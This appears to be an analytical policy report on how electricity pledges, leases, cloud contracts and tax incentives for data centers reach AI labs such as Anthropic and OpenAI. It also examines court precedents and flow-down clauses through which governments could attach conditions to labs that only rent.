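In early 2026, several AI companies promised to protect the public from these costs. Anthropic's promise, in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* (2026), is the most relevant to a lab that rents. The company said it would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need and bring new power generation online to match their use. Where the new generation isn't ready, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover the effect on other customers' prices.

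Anthropic applied these commitments directly to data centers that partners develop for its own work. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it said only that it was exploring further ways to deal with its effect on prices. Hawesville appears to belong to the first group, because TeraWulf is building it and Anthropic will be the tenant. So Anthropic has publicly accepted a duty for a site it doesn't own. Its promise would cover the higher prices that other people pay, which goes beyond the power contract's requirement that the data center pay for what it buys.

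But nobody in Kentucky has an obvious way to enforce it. The commission can enforce the power contract against Justified DataPower, but that company made no promise about other people's prices. In August, Governor Andy Beshear ordered data center developers to show how they would protect residential ratepayers. TeraWulf responded with its energy plan and argued that the contract needed no changes. The plan makes commitments for TeraWulf and its subsidiary, and mentions Anthropic only as a tenant, investor and employer.

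OpenAI promised in January that its Stargate sites would pay their own way on energy. At one of them, in Saline Township, that promise relies on what the project will pay DTE for power and batteries. If those payments fell short, Michigan's regulators could act against DTE, and DTE could act against Green Chile Ventures, but neither the regulators nor DTE has a known claim against OpenAI.

Georgia should be different because OpenAI is the customer, so Georgia Power can enforce whatever the contract makes OpenAI pay. The commission can review how the utility recovers its remaining costs. OpenAI has also promised to reduce its power use during periods of high demand before residential customers are affected. In Kentucky, Big Rivers has a contractual right to cut the data center's power before households' in a severe grid emergency. It is unknown whether Georgia Power has a similar right. OpenAI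 plans to put its commitments in a "Georgia Community Compact", which could make them easier to enforce if the county or the state signs it and it includes remedies for breach.

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a federally promoted promise on power supply and grid upgrades, has the most signers and the least precise duties. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House in March 2026, but Anthropic did not. The pledge is voluntary and gives ratepayers no right to sue. It is most useful where the signer is also the utility's customer, because a regulator can then write the same terms into a tariff. Oracle and OpenAI signed the pledge, but a different company signed the power contract at Saline Township.

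These promises are some evidence that labs will accept duties for buildings they rent, at least when the duties are cheap. Anthropic's computing equipment at Hawesville will cost about $10 billion, or $2 billion a year if it lasts five years. The fees and transmission charges that protect other customers are about 1% of that yearly cost, and the whole power bill is about 12%. A lab that agrees to pay its electricity costs might still refuse a condition that could delay a model.

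Anthropic could make its own promise enforceable by guaranteeing Justified DataPower's payments or signing a separate agreement with the cooperatives. It has reportedly guaranteed up to $500 million of another landlord's power contract, so it is willing to take on such liability when a project needs it. For Hawesville, the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *View Post Case Referenced Correspondence for* (2026) lists a noise study and a supplemental energy plan since the commission's approval, both filed by TeraWulf's subsidiary.

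## How much of the benefit reaches the labs

If Hancock County cut the property tax on the Hawesville data center, TeraWulf, the landlord, would get a smaller bill. Anthropic would save money only if its lease, or a later negotiation, lowered what it pays TeraWulf. Securities filings include some of the terms that determine who saves. They seldom show how the companies arrived at a price, so estimating the labs' share also requires economic analysis.

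### Building leases

Under a triple-net lease, like the one in the Corliss and Tern example, a property-tax cut made after signing automatically lowers the tenant's costs. OpenAI's affiliate reportedly has such leases on both buildings in Milam County, Texas, so it would get all of any later cut there.

A tax cut that the landlord has already secured may work differently. Suppose a tenant is willing to pay $112 million a year for a building, including property tax. If the tax is $12 million, the landlord can charge $100 million in rent. If the county has already cut the tax to $2 million, the landlord can charge $110 million. The tenant pays $112 million in both cases, and the landlord keeps the $10 million saving. How much a tenant gains from an existing tax cut therefore depends on what else it could have rented.

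TeraWulf's lease to Anthropic at Hawesville runs for 20 years, with two five-year renewal options, and covers about 401 megawatts of computing load. TeraWulf (2026) values the lease at about $19 billion, an average of $950 million a year, or roughly $2.4 million per megawatt per year. Data Center Frontier notes that payments will vary from year to year, because rent on each phase starts when TeraWulf delivers it and the lease includes rent increases.

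Data Center Frontier's account doesn't mention who pays the property tax or the electricity bill. The site's power should cost roughly $233 million a year at market prices, which can change. A landlord that absorbed that cost for 20 years would be taking a big risk, so Anthropic probably reimburses the landlord. If so, public help with the site's electricity would directly lower Anthropic's costs, but Anthropic's promise to pay for grid upgrades would offset part of any gain.

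Anthropic pays energy costs at other sites too. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of its 20-year power and data center arrangements require it to pay fuel costs without a cap, and some planned sites have their own gas plants. A tax cut on natural gas would reach Anthropic there, but a property-tax cut for the gas plant might stay with the plant's owner.

At Lake Mariner, a TeraWulf campus in New York, a saving for TeraWulf would have to pass through two contracts to reach Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Fluidstack rents the buildings from TeraWulf for an initial ten years, and that Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for operating services. If TeraWulf passed on half of a tax cut to Fluidstack, and Fluidstack passed on half of that to Anthropic, Anthropic would get a quarter of the cut.

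Long leases also limit what a lab can gain from future changes in the market. By 2035 other buildings may be cheap and plentiful, but Anthropic will still owe the agreed rent at Hawesville. Long construction delays can give TeraWulf's customers a right to terminate, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf’s AI Leasing Revenue Reaches 71% as Data Center Shift Accelerates*. Once the buildings open, TeraWulf will have little reason to reduce the rent before the first renewal in the late 2040s. Google has guaranteed the leases, Moadel (2026) reports in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*, so TeraWulf can collect from Google if Anthropic stops paying.

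### Cloud contracts with agreed prices

A cloud customer pays an agreed price for working computers. The provider pays the taxes on the chips, and pays for the building and electricity either directly or through its own lease. If any of those costs fall during the contract, the provider keeps the saving. The customer can ask for a lower price at renewal, but will probably get one only if a competing provider offers it.

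CoreWeave has both kinds of contract, one with its landlords and one with its customers. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that became one of those landlords, announced 12-year agreements in 2024 that pass electricity costs through to CoreWeave. According to the prospectus for CoreWeave's 2025 share offering, its customer contracts typically last two to five years. Most are take-or-pay, and customers typically pay 15% to 25% of the total in advance. CoreWeave therefore gains if power at one of these sites gets cheaper, while its customers keep paying what they agreed to.

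CoreWeave would have many uses for such a saving. In the first quarter of 2026 it had revenue of about $2.1 billion, net interest expense of $536 million and a net loss of $740 million, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). It also held about $7.5 billion of deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for computing it hasn't yet delivered. A tax cut today is unlikely to change the price of that computing.

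The terms of CoreWeave's deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, are harder to find. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found the deal mentioned in a CoreWeave press release but in none of the company's 2026 securities filings up to July.

More is public about Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months. It also reports that either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, Forlini reports. There are now two agreements, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could leave the first by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

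The reported price is a flat monthly sum, so SpaceX would keep a new tax cut at first. But Anthropic could threaten to leave within months, which it can't do at Hawesville. Anthropic could therefore benefit from a saving sooner under the SpaceX contracts than under a 20-year lease with a fixed rent, provided that it had another source of computing capacity. SpaceX can also threaten to end the contracts if another customer offers more.

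Computing is scarce for now, which favors sellers. A lab that is already paying extra to get computing quickly is in a poor position to demand a share of its supplier's tax relief. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and its amended prospectus said this computing costs significantly more than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX earned about the same amount that quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

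Cost increases may reach Anthropic more easily than savings. The amended prospectus warns that if its suppliers' financing becomes unavailable or more expensive, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered." The reported terms don't require suppliers to cut prices when financing gets cheaper.

Some of these deals could still change, because about $214 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments at that point depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or came with termination rights. Nearly all of that $214 billion is due after September 2027. A later filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, with about half due after 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Anthropic's own customers are mostly free to leave (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). If demand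 for AI fell, computing would get cheaper for new buyers while Anthropic kept paying the old prices.

### Companies that exist to buy chips for Anthropic

Anthropic gets many of its chips through special purpose vehicles, which are companies created for a single transaction. The first large one, AI XPV Platform, is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. It works as follows:

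1. Investors lend the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
2. The vehicle buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and must cover much of any remaining shortfall.

Epoch AI found that lenders with Broadcom's protection accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, $24 billion, while lenders on a smaller, unprotected part wanted 8.5%. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's support is worth less than that, because part of the difference reflects the protected lenders' right to be repaid first. For comparison, the federal loans to Georgia Power and Alabama Power should save those utilities a little over $300 million a year on $26.5 billion.

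A lower interest rate probably helps Anthropic here. The vehicle has no other business, and it needs less rent if its loans are cheaper. A public loan guarantee for such a vehicle would probably benefit the lab in the same way, and more reliably than a guarantee for a utility would, because a regulator divides a utility's savings among millions of customers.

Whether Anthropic benefits from federal depreciation is less certain. The vehicle is probably the tax owner of the chips, so it or its investors would take the deduction. Taking the full deduction in the first year instead of on the ordinary schedule would be worth about $1.1 billion on $34.5 billion of equipment, at the same 10% interest rate. The investors set up the vehicle after the July 2025 tax law, so Anthropic could have negotiated lower rent in return. If Congress changed the rules now, the effect on Anthropic would depend on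 the lease, since equipment leases often require the tenant to compensate the owner for lost tax benefits.

In October 2026 four financial firms committed $63 billion to a second, larger vehicle for Broadcom chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom will support the equipment's value at the end of the lease, up to the amount of the senior debt, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). If Broadcom and the investors bear the risk that the chips lose their value, Anthropic is unlikely to be the tax owner.

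Broadcom also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent on some equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Putting off $1 billion of rent for one year costs about $93 million. The Texas sales tax on $1 billion of equipment is $62.5 million, so cheaper borrowing could easily be worth more to a lab than a sales-tax exemption.

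| Contract | Length | What the customer rents | Who gains from a tax cut made after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI affiliate's leases, Milam County | 15 years | Buildings | The affiliate, if the cut is in property tax |
| Anthropic's lease, Hawesville | 20 years | Buildings | Whichever company pays the tax under the lease |
| Anthropic's lease from AI XPV Platform | 5 years | Chips | Depends on the lease's tax terms |
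| Typical CoreWeave customer contract | 2 to 5 years | Working computers | CoreWeave, until renewal |
| Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX | Through 2029, with 90 days' notice after an initial period | Working computers | SpaceX, until Anthropic renegotiates or leaves |

Outsiders can't check how much of any earlier tax relief the parties built into these prices. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out the price of each unit of chips in the Broadcom documents. It can even be hard to confirm that a contract exists. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business relationships, only four of which appeared by name in both the prospectus and the partner's filings.

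### How suppliers and buyers divide a subsidy

Economists estimate how suppliers and buyers divide a subsidy from two numbers. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which suppliers increase the amount they offer when the price they receive rises by 1%. Demand elasticity is the percentage change in the amount buyers want when the price they pay rises by 1%. It is normally negative, so the formula uses its absolute value, which drops the minus sign:

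**Share reaching buyers = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)**

Suppose the government gives suppliers a subsidy worth 10% of the price, the supply elasticity is 0.2 and the absolute demand elasticity is 1. If the buyers' price falls by *x* percent, suppliers receive 10 − *x* percent more than before, so they offer 0.2 × (10 − *x*) percent more computing. Buyers want *x* percent more. These two increases must be equal, so *x* is about 1.7. Buyers get about 1.7 of the 10 percentage points, or 17% of the subsidy, and suppliers keep the rest.

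With a supply elasticity of 5, the same calculation gives buyers 83%. The table shows other combinations.

| Supply elasticity | Buyers' share if demand elasticity is 0.5 | Buyers' share if it is 1 | Buyers' share if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29% | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 91% | 83% | 71% |

Suppliers keep most of the subsidy when they can't build many more data centers. Labs go on bidding against each other for nearly the same number, so a tax cut barely lowers the prices they pay.

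That seems close to the present situation. Anthropic typically arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it is available, and says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment." Sites with power are especially scarce. Data Center Frontier reports that grid studies, power shortages and equipment delays can hold up a project by several years. TeraWulf acquired the Hawesville site for a total of about $302 million and had a $19 billion lease within five months. It must still pay for construction, but a landlord with a site like that can find a tenant without sharing a tax cut.

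Supply should respond more over a longer period. The companies behind AI XPV Platform hope to support more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for frontier labs through 2028. If power companies and chip factories expand too, the supply elasticity could rise well above 1. On $10 billion of servers, the Texas exemption is worth $625 million. If demand elasticity is 1, a supplier would pass on about $104 million of that at a supply elasticity of 0.2 and about $521 million at 5. A large project in Texas keeps its exemption for 20 years, so labs may get a growing share of the benefit as supply expands and old contracts end.

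How much of the subsidy reaches labs also depends on how elastic their demand for computing is, which is hard to say. A lab that must keep up with competitors may buy almost as much computing when the price rises, which implies low elasticity. But cheaper computing also makes more uses of AI worthwhile. If labs respond by buying much more, they push the price back up, and some of the subsidy goes to suppliers instead.

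The formula assumes that many suppliers compete and that all of them get the subsidy. Neither is quite true here. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its three big cloud suppliers also compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs." A tax abatement in one county is too small to move the national price, so a landlord that can charge that price may keep nearly all of the tax savings.

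The rents at two TeraWulf projects are consistent with that. The Abernathy lease in Texas was expected to bring in about $9.5 billion over 25 years for 168 megawatts, or $2.3 million per megawatt a year. That is within 5% of the average at Hawesville, although the two states have different taxes and electricity markets. This could easily be a coincidence, since there are only two leases and they differ in length and scheduled rent increases.

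Even if the whole sales-tax exemption were passed on to a lab, the lab's costs would fall only modestly. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that recent deals for complete computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips cost about $16 million per megawatt a year. The building lease at Hawesville costs about 15% as much per megawatt, so tax relief on chips should matter more than tax relief on buildings.

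Suppose 100 megawatts of computing costs a lab $1.6 billion a year and uses $3.5 billion of chips, roughly the same spending per megawatt as AI XPV Platform's. The Texas exemption would save the provider about $219 million when it buys the chips, or $44 million a year over five years, which is 2.7% of the yearly price. The lab's price would fall by about 0.5% if 17% of the saving reached it, and by about 2.3% if 83% did. Nvidia systems may cost more per megawatt than TPUs, which would raise these percentages somewhat.

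### Evidence from earlier tax cuts

The best-known study of how equipment makers respond to tax relief is Austan Goolsbee's *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1998). Goolsbee used price data on 22 types of business equipment from 1959 to 1988, when Congress repeatedly introduced, changed and removed investment tax credits. The value of the tax breaks changed by different amounts for different types of equipment, so Goolsbee could test whether prices rose more for the types that got more relief.

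A 10% investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7%, so sellers captured between a third and two-thirds of the benefit. The effect lasted several years and was larger for equipment with long order backlogs and little competition from imports. Goolsbee estimated a short-run supply elasticity of about 1. If demand elasticity is also 1, the formula gives buyers half of the subsidy.

Even a lab that claims a tax exemption itself, as Anthropic can in Texas, may not keep the full benefit. If most large American buyers have the same exemption, chip makers can charge more, and part of Anthropic's tax relief may go to Nvidia or Broadcom.

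Goolsbee's result is hard to apply to AI chips because two features of the market have opposite effects on how much of a subsidy sellers capture. AI chips have long backlogs and few makers, which suggests that sellers would capture a lot of it. But the makers sell worldwide, and a tax break in one country, let alone one state, applies to only part of their sales. They could send more chips to the subsidized buyers without making more in total, so supply to those buyers may be quite elastic, in which case sellers would capture less.

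Karl Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, challenged this finding in *Tax Incentives, Material Inputs, and the Supply Curve for Capital Equipment* (1999). He argued that some of the price increases came from rising material costs in the 1970s. After accounting for those costs, he found little sign that tax incentives raised equipment prices. Goolsbee's study is still good evidence that suppliers can capture a tax break meant for buyers, but its range of 3.5% to 7% isn't a reliable forecast for chips.

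*Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?* (Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar, 2016) compares changes in state business taxes between 1980 and 2010 with changes in wages, rents, population and the number of businesses in nearly 500 local areas. The tax changes include changes to the rules that decide how much of a multistate company's profit each state can tax. The paper then uses an economic model to estimate who gained.

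Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar (2016) estimated that firm owners received about 40% of the benefit of state corporate tax cuts, workers 30% to 35%, and landowners 25% to 30%. Landowners gain because a tax cut attracts businesses and workers, who then compete for property. Clément Malgouyres, Thierry Mayer and Clément Mazet-Sonilhac (2023) later found that the model omitted an effect implied by its own assumptions. After correcting this, they estimated that firm owners received closer to 25%.

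The division would probably differ for data centers. A finished data center employs few people, so workers should get less than a third. Owners of land with a large grid connection may get more than landowners did in the study, because such land is scarce. Another difference is that the study covers general taxes on business income, whereas a county usually negotiates a property-tax abatement for one project.

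A more basic problem with applying the study to labs is that it doesn't measure how much customers gain, and a lab that rents is a customer of the firm that gets the tax cut. If a developer receives 40% of an abatement as the firm owner, its tenant may get some of that or nothing. The study is more useful for showing that the company named in a tax law can lose much of the benefit to others, including owners of nearby property.

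### The tax credit OpenAI asked for

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to support extending a tax credit for semiconductor factories to AI data centers. The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, created by the CHIPS Act of 2022, covers part of the cost of building and equipping these factories, and Congress had just raised it from 25% to 35%. In its letter to Michael Kratsios, who led the Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI proposed that the credit also cover makers of AI servers and parts for the electric grid, such as transformers and the special steel inside them.

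OpenAI argued that the wider credit would lower the cost of capital, make early investments less risky and draw in private money. It said this would relieve bottlenecks and speed up AI construction in the United States. The letter also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, and for faster permits.

On $10 billion of qualifying property, the 35% credit would be worth $3.5 billion, more than five times the $625 million that the Texas sales-tax exemption is worth on the same amount. The credit would also be much larger than those in Goolsbee's data, so it could affect equipment prices more than they did.

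At the time, OpenAI mostly rented its data centers. An investment credit normally goes to the property's owner, so at a campus like Abilene, Crusoe would claim it for the buildings and Oracle would claim it for the chips, if chips qualified. OpenAI lobbied for the credit anyway, which suggests that it expected to gain from its suppliers' tax relief. It may also have been thinking of sites it might own later.

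Its stated reasons are less about cheaper rent than about getting more data centers built soon. A lab with too little computing might prefer getting an extra gigawatt one year sooner to a discount of a few percent. Under the formula, the request for transformers and steel was also well chosen, because more production of scarce parts would let suppliers build more data centers, and labs would then get a larger share of every other subsidy.

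OpenAI's lobbying letter is weak evidence of the size of the benefit, because the company had a strong incentive to emphasize the credit's benefits to the country and didn't need to estimate its own savings. OpenAI has also distinguished between kinds of support. In November 2025, after an outcry over its chief financial officer's remark about a federal "backstop", chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. A tax credit for the companies that build them would still lower the cost of capital, without giving the government a contract with OpenAI.

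## What courts and older subsidy programs show about binding tenants and customers

A lab can benefit from a subsidy to its landlord or cloud provider without promising the government anything. Airlines were once in a similar position, because they used runways that federal grants had paid for. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that a duty attached to those grants bound only the airports, not the airlines.

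### Airports, airlines and the duty attached to federal money

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bans discrimination against disabled people in any program or activity that receives federal financial assistance. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, wrote detailed rules under Section 504 but applied them only to the few airlines that received federal subsidies themselves. Paralyzed Veterans of America and two other groups sued. A federal appeals court ruled for them, reasoning that airport grants and the air traffic control system assisted every airline.

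The groups then lost 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States Department of Transportation v. Paralyzed Veterans of America* (1986). Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion noted that the grant law gave money to airport operators and "not a single penny" to airlines. Powell reasoned that Congress attaches a duty like Section 504 to its money as a kind of contract, and the recipient can accept both or refuse both. Airlines had no such choice because the grants went only to airport operators.

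The groups had argued that airlines received federal aid in the form of runways, which airports built with the grant money. Powell answered that this confused the parties Congress meant to benefit with the parties it meant to fund. Aid doesn't have to be money, but the recipient is still whoever the grant law gives it to. Otherwise, trucking companies might owe the same duty because they depend on federally funded highways. The government ran air traffic control directly, so although many parties benefited from it, none was a recipient of aid.

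Most labs that rent are in a similar position to the airlines. OpenAI, for example, will buy electricity from Georgia Power, which receives Energy Department loans. But a lab is more like an airport when the law gives the relief to the lab itself, as Texas does when it registers Anthropic as an occupant.

The Court was also interpreting one statute. It said that a duty on those who receive aid doesn't bind those who merely benefit from it, but it didn't say that the Constitution prevents Congress from binding beneficiaries.

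Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by two colleagues, dissented. He reasoned that for most people the benefit of an airport is the chance to fly, and airlines decide who gets that chance and on what terms. He concluded that airlines had the power to deny disabled people the benefits of a federal program even if the airlines received none of its money.

Marshall also suggested that the Transportation Department could make every federally aided airport require airlines, in their leases, to follow the rules on disabled passengers, since an airline needs a lease to serve an airport. A senior department official had told Congress in 1984 that the department had this power. The majority didn't rule on the idea. Similarly, for other civil rights duties, airports that take federal grants must now put non-discrimination clauses in leases of space that the grants helped to build or improve.

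The National Council on Disability (2004) noted that the ruling exempted most airlines. The *Air Carrier Access Act of 1986* (U.S. Congress, 1986) became law 97 days later. Its main provision begins "No air carrier may discriminate" and doesn't mention funding, so an airline can't escape the duty by refusing a subsidy.

Even a direct law can take a long time to work. The Air Carrier Access Act gave the Transportation Department 120 days to issue rules, but the department issued them in March 1990, about three years late. Two federal appeals courts have held that passengers can't sue airlines under the act, so they depend on the department to enforce it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Air Carrier Access Act (ACAA)* (2009). The airlines' duties are still in dispute. Major airlines went to court over a December 2024 rule on the treatment of passengers who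 use wheelchairs, according to Democracy Forward's *Defending Safety and Dignity for Air Travelers With Disabilities*.

### When aid that passes through someone else counts

Grove City College refused all direct government aid, but many of its students paid their fees with federal grants. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that these grants made the college a recipient under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education. Congress had created the grants to pay for education, so it didn't matter that the money went to the students first. The Court refused to count the wider "economic ripple effects" of the aid.

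The Court also limited the duty to the college's financial aid program. Congress reversed that limit with the Civil Rights Restoration Act of 1987, so aid to any part of a college now puts the whole college under Title IX. For most businesses, the act covers only the plant or site that got the aid, unless the aid went to the company as a whole.

Grove City College responded by leaving the grant program, according to *The Grove City College Case*, an article on the religious news site The Aquila Report.

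The U.S. Supreme Court drew the line more sharply in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Smith* (1999). Renee Smith, a volleyball player, accused the NCAA, which governs college sports, of sex discrimination. Its member colleges received federal money and paid dues to the NCAA. The justices held unanimously that the dues didn't make the NCAA a recipient of federal funds, since nobody claimed that the colleges had paid them with federal money earmarked for dues.

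By this logic, the amount of a subsidy that reaches a lab doesn't determine whether the lab has a duty. If Corliss, the hypothetical landlord, passes $4 million of its tax cut on to Tern through lower rent, Tern is in much the same position as the NCAA. The same would be true if Tern got the full $10 million. The county would have a better argument if it had granted the tax cut expressly to lower Tern's rent, because Corliss would then resemble the Grove City students.

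One argument the Court left undecided was that an organization takes on the duty when a recipient gives it control of a funded program. Lower courts have since divided over this. The argument might matter at a subsidized campus that a landlord owns and a lab runs, but a lab that controls the computers doesn't necessarily control the program that got the money.

Data center support also comes in forms that funding laws may not cover. Much of it is tax relief, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that a private school's tax-exempt status was not federal financial assistance under Title IX. Title IX's enforcement section covers grants and loans but excludes "a contract of insurance or guaranty", and the big energy loans rely on federal guarantees. A government that wants to attach duties to tax relief or guarantees should say so explicitly.

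### The restaurant in the public parking garage

The U.S. Supreme Court has bound a tenant to a duty its lease didn't mention. In August 1958, the Eagle Coffee Shoppe, a restaurant that rented space in a public parking garage in Wilmington, Delaware, refused to serve a man because he was Black. In *Burton v. Wilmington Parking Authority* (1961), the Court held that the restaurant had to obey the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection as if the lease had required it.

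The Court relied on a combination of facts. A public agency owned the land and building, and paid for repairs. The agency needed rent from businesses to make the garage pay for itself. The garage and the restaurant brought each other customers, and the agency's tax exemption covered improvements that Eagle attached to the building. The Court warned that it wasn't setting a rule for every government lease.

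Later decisions have narrowed *Burton* a great deal. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1999) called *Burton*'s test "vague". The Court said *Burton* doesn't cover private businesses, even heavily regulated ones, that provide services the state wouldn't necessarily provide itself.

A Chapter 100 deal in Missouri is a little like *Burton* in its legal form, since the county takes title to the data center and leases it back to the company. But the county doesn't normally maintain the building or run a public service in it, so a court would probably not treat the company as part of the government. Even if it did, the company would take on constitutional duties such as equal protection, but the Constitution doesn't require anyone to test an AI model.

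*Burton* is more useful as a guide to drafting. The Court pointed out that the parking agency could have used the lease to require Eagle to serve everyone. Marshall recommended much the same thing for airports 25 years later.

### Programs that extended the duty in writing

Some programs have done this, or have reached third parties by other written terms.

| Program | Third party | How the duty reaches it | Who checks |
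|---|---|---|---|
| Federal equal-opportunity order, 1965 to 2025 | Subcontractors and vendors | A clause in each subcontract | The Labor Department |
| Defense cybersecurity clause | Subcontractors and some cloud providers | A clause in each subcontract, and a security standard for outside clouds | Contractors themselves at first, with growing use of outside assessors |
| CHIPS Act grants | Companies in the recipient's corporate group | The recipient can lose its grant for what they do | The Commerce Department |
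| New York City wage order, 2014 | Tenants of subsidized buildings | A clause in each lease | The city's consumer affairs department |

President Lyndon Johnson's Executive Order 11246 is the classic example of a flow-down clause in federal purchasing. It prohibited federal contractors from discriminating in employment and, with some exemptions, made them repeat the prohibition in their subcontracts and purchase orders so that it would be "binding upon each subcontractor or vendor". The Labor Department audited employers, and the government could bar violators from future contracts.

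There is some evidence that it worked. The economist Conrad Miller found in 2017 that the Black share of an employer's workforce rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the order first covered the employer, and kept growing even after the employer stopped being a contractor. But the study doesn't separate subcontractors from direct contractors, so it can't show how well the duty worked when it was passed down. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and other obligations that depend on an executive order can end the same way, even if they were written into contracts.

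The Defense Department's cybersecurity clause is closer to what a government might want from a lab. Contractors that hold sensitive defense information must follow a federal security standard, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and include the clause in any subcontract that involves such information. Any outside cloud provider they use to store the information must also meet a set standard.

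For years contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance. The department's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not consistently using the required security controls. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a certification system that requires some contractors to get an outside assessment and to check that their subcontractors have the right certification. By then thousands of companies had the clause in their contracts, but that hadn't been enough to make them follow it.

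The CHIPS Act of 2022, which funds American semiconductor factories, restricts grant recipients and the rest of their corporate groups, which broadly means companies linked by at least 80% ownership. A recipient must agree that for ten years no company in the group will make a "significant transaction" involving the "material expansion" of its chipmaking capacity in China and certain other countries, with exceptions for older types of chips. Recipients must tell the Commerce Department about transactions that might break the rule, and the department can recover the entire grant for a violation. The tax credit that OpenAI asked the White House to widen has a similar restriction.

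The other companies in the group don't have to sign, because the recipient pays if they break the rule. A term like this could help in Effingham County, Georgia, where the tax deal is with Octans, an OpenAI affiliate. The county could take back the tax relief over OpenAI's conduct, even though OpenAI never signed. The same term wouldn't reach Anthropic through TeraWulf, since neither company owns the other. But a county could adapt the term to make a landlord repay its abatement if a tenant refused a requirement such as an outside security review. The landlord would then have a strong reason to put that requirement in the lease.

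Commerce is not publicly known to have recovered a grant over expansion in China, so the threat of recovery is largely untested. The government has given up other rights to recover CHIPS money. When it took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, it agreed to drop the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had already paid the company. The act itself limits expansion in China, so officials should have less freedom to give up those limits in a deal.

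New York City's wage rule is the closest match for a data center lease. In 2012 the city council passed the Fair Wages for New Yorkers Act over Mayor Michael Bloomberg's veto. The act required businesses receiving at least $1 million in city subsidies to pay at least $10 an hour with benefits, or $11.50 without. The original proposal also covered tenants in subsidized buildings, but the council dropped most of them in a compromise. A shopping center developer could therefore take the subsidy and pay its own few employees the required wage, while the shops paid their much larger staffs less.

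Mayor Bill de Blasio extended the rule to tenants by executive order in September 2014 and raised the minimum wage for workers without benefits to $13.13 an hour. Developers of new projects had to put the wage requirement in their leases, and the city's Department of Consumer Affairs could investigate. Some employers, including small businesses, remained exempt. The city expected the number of workers covered to rise from about 1,200 to 18,000 over five years.

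Those figures are forecasts, and it is hard to tell how much the order raised pay. New York's general minimum wage reached $15 for larger employers in the city at the end of 2018, so many of the tenants would soon have had to pay about as much anyway. The forecasts do suggest that changing a single definition can greatly widen a rule's coverage. Including tenants was expected to multiply it by 15 without changing who received the subsidies.

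### Constitutional limits on the conditions

In 1984 Congress passed a law to withhold a small share of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *South Dakota v. Dole* in 1987, but set limits on what Congress can demand from states in return for money.

The spending must serve the general welfare, a matter on which courts defer to Congress. Congress must state the condition clearly enough for a state to know what it is accepting. The condition should relate to the federal interest in the program, though the U.S. Supreme Court admitted that its earlier cases had suggested this without much elaboration. The condition must not violate another part of the Constitution. And the financial pressure can't amount to compulsion.

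These limits would apply if Congress tried to reach labs through the states. Suppose Congress threatened to withhold highway money from Texas unless the state required every occupant on its data center register to report security breaches. Texas could argue that the condition had nothing to do with roads. Congress would have a better case if it attached the same condition to grants for protecting the electric grid, and a stronger one still if the condition covered only breaches of systems that could disrupt the grid.

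A private company has fewer of these protections. In *Grove City*, the Court said that Congress may attach "reasonable and unambiguous conditions" to aid that a private college is free to refuse, so the terms must be clear for companies as well as states. But the protection against compulsion exists largely to keep state governments independent, and a company that objects to a condition is usually expected to decline the money. The law is less settled on how closely a condition on a private company must relate to the program. A federal agency also needs authority from Congress for any condition it adds, and Section 1706 mentions only what a utility owes its customers and communities.

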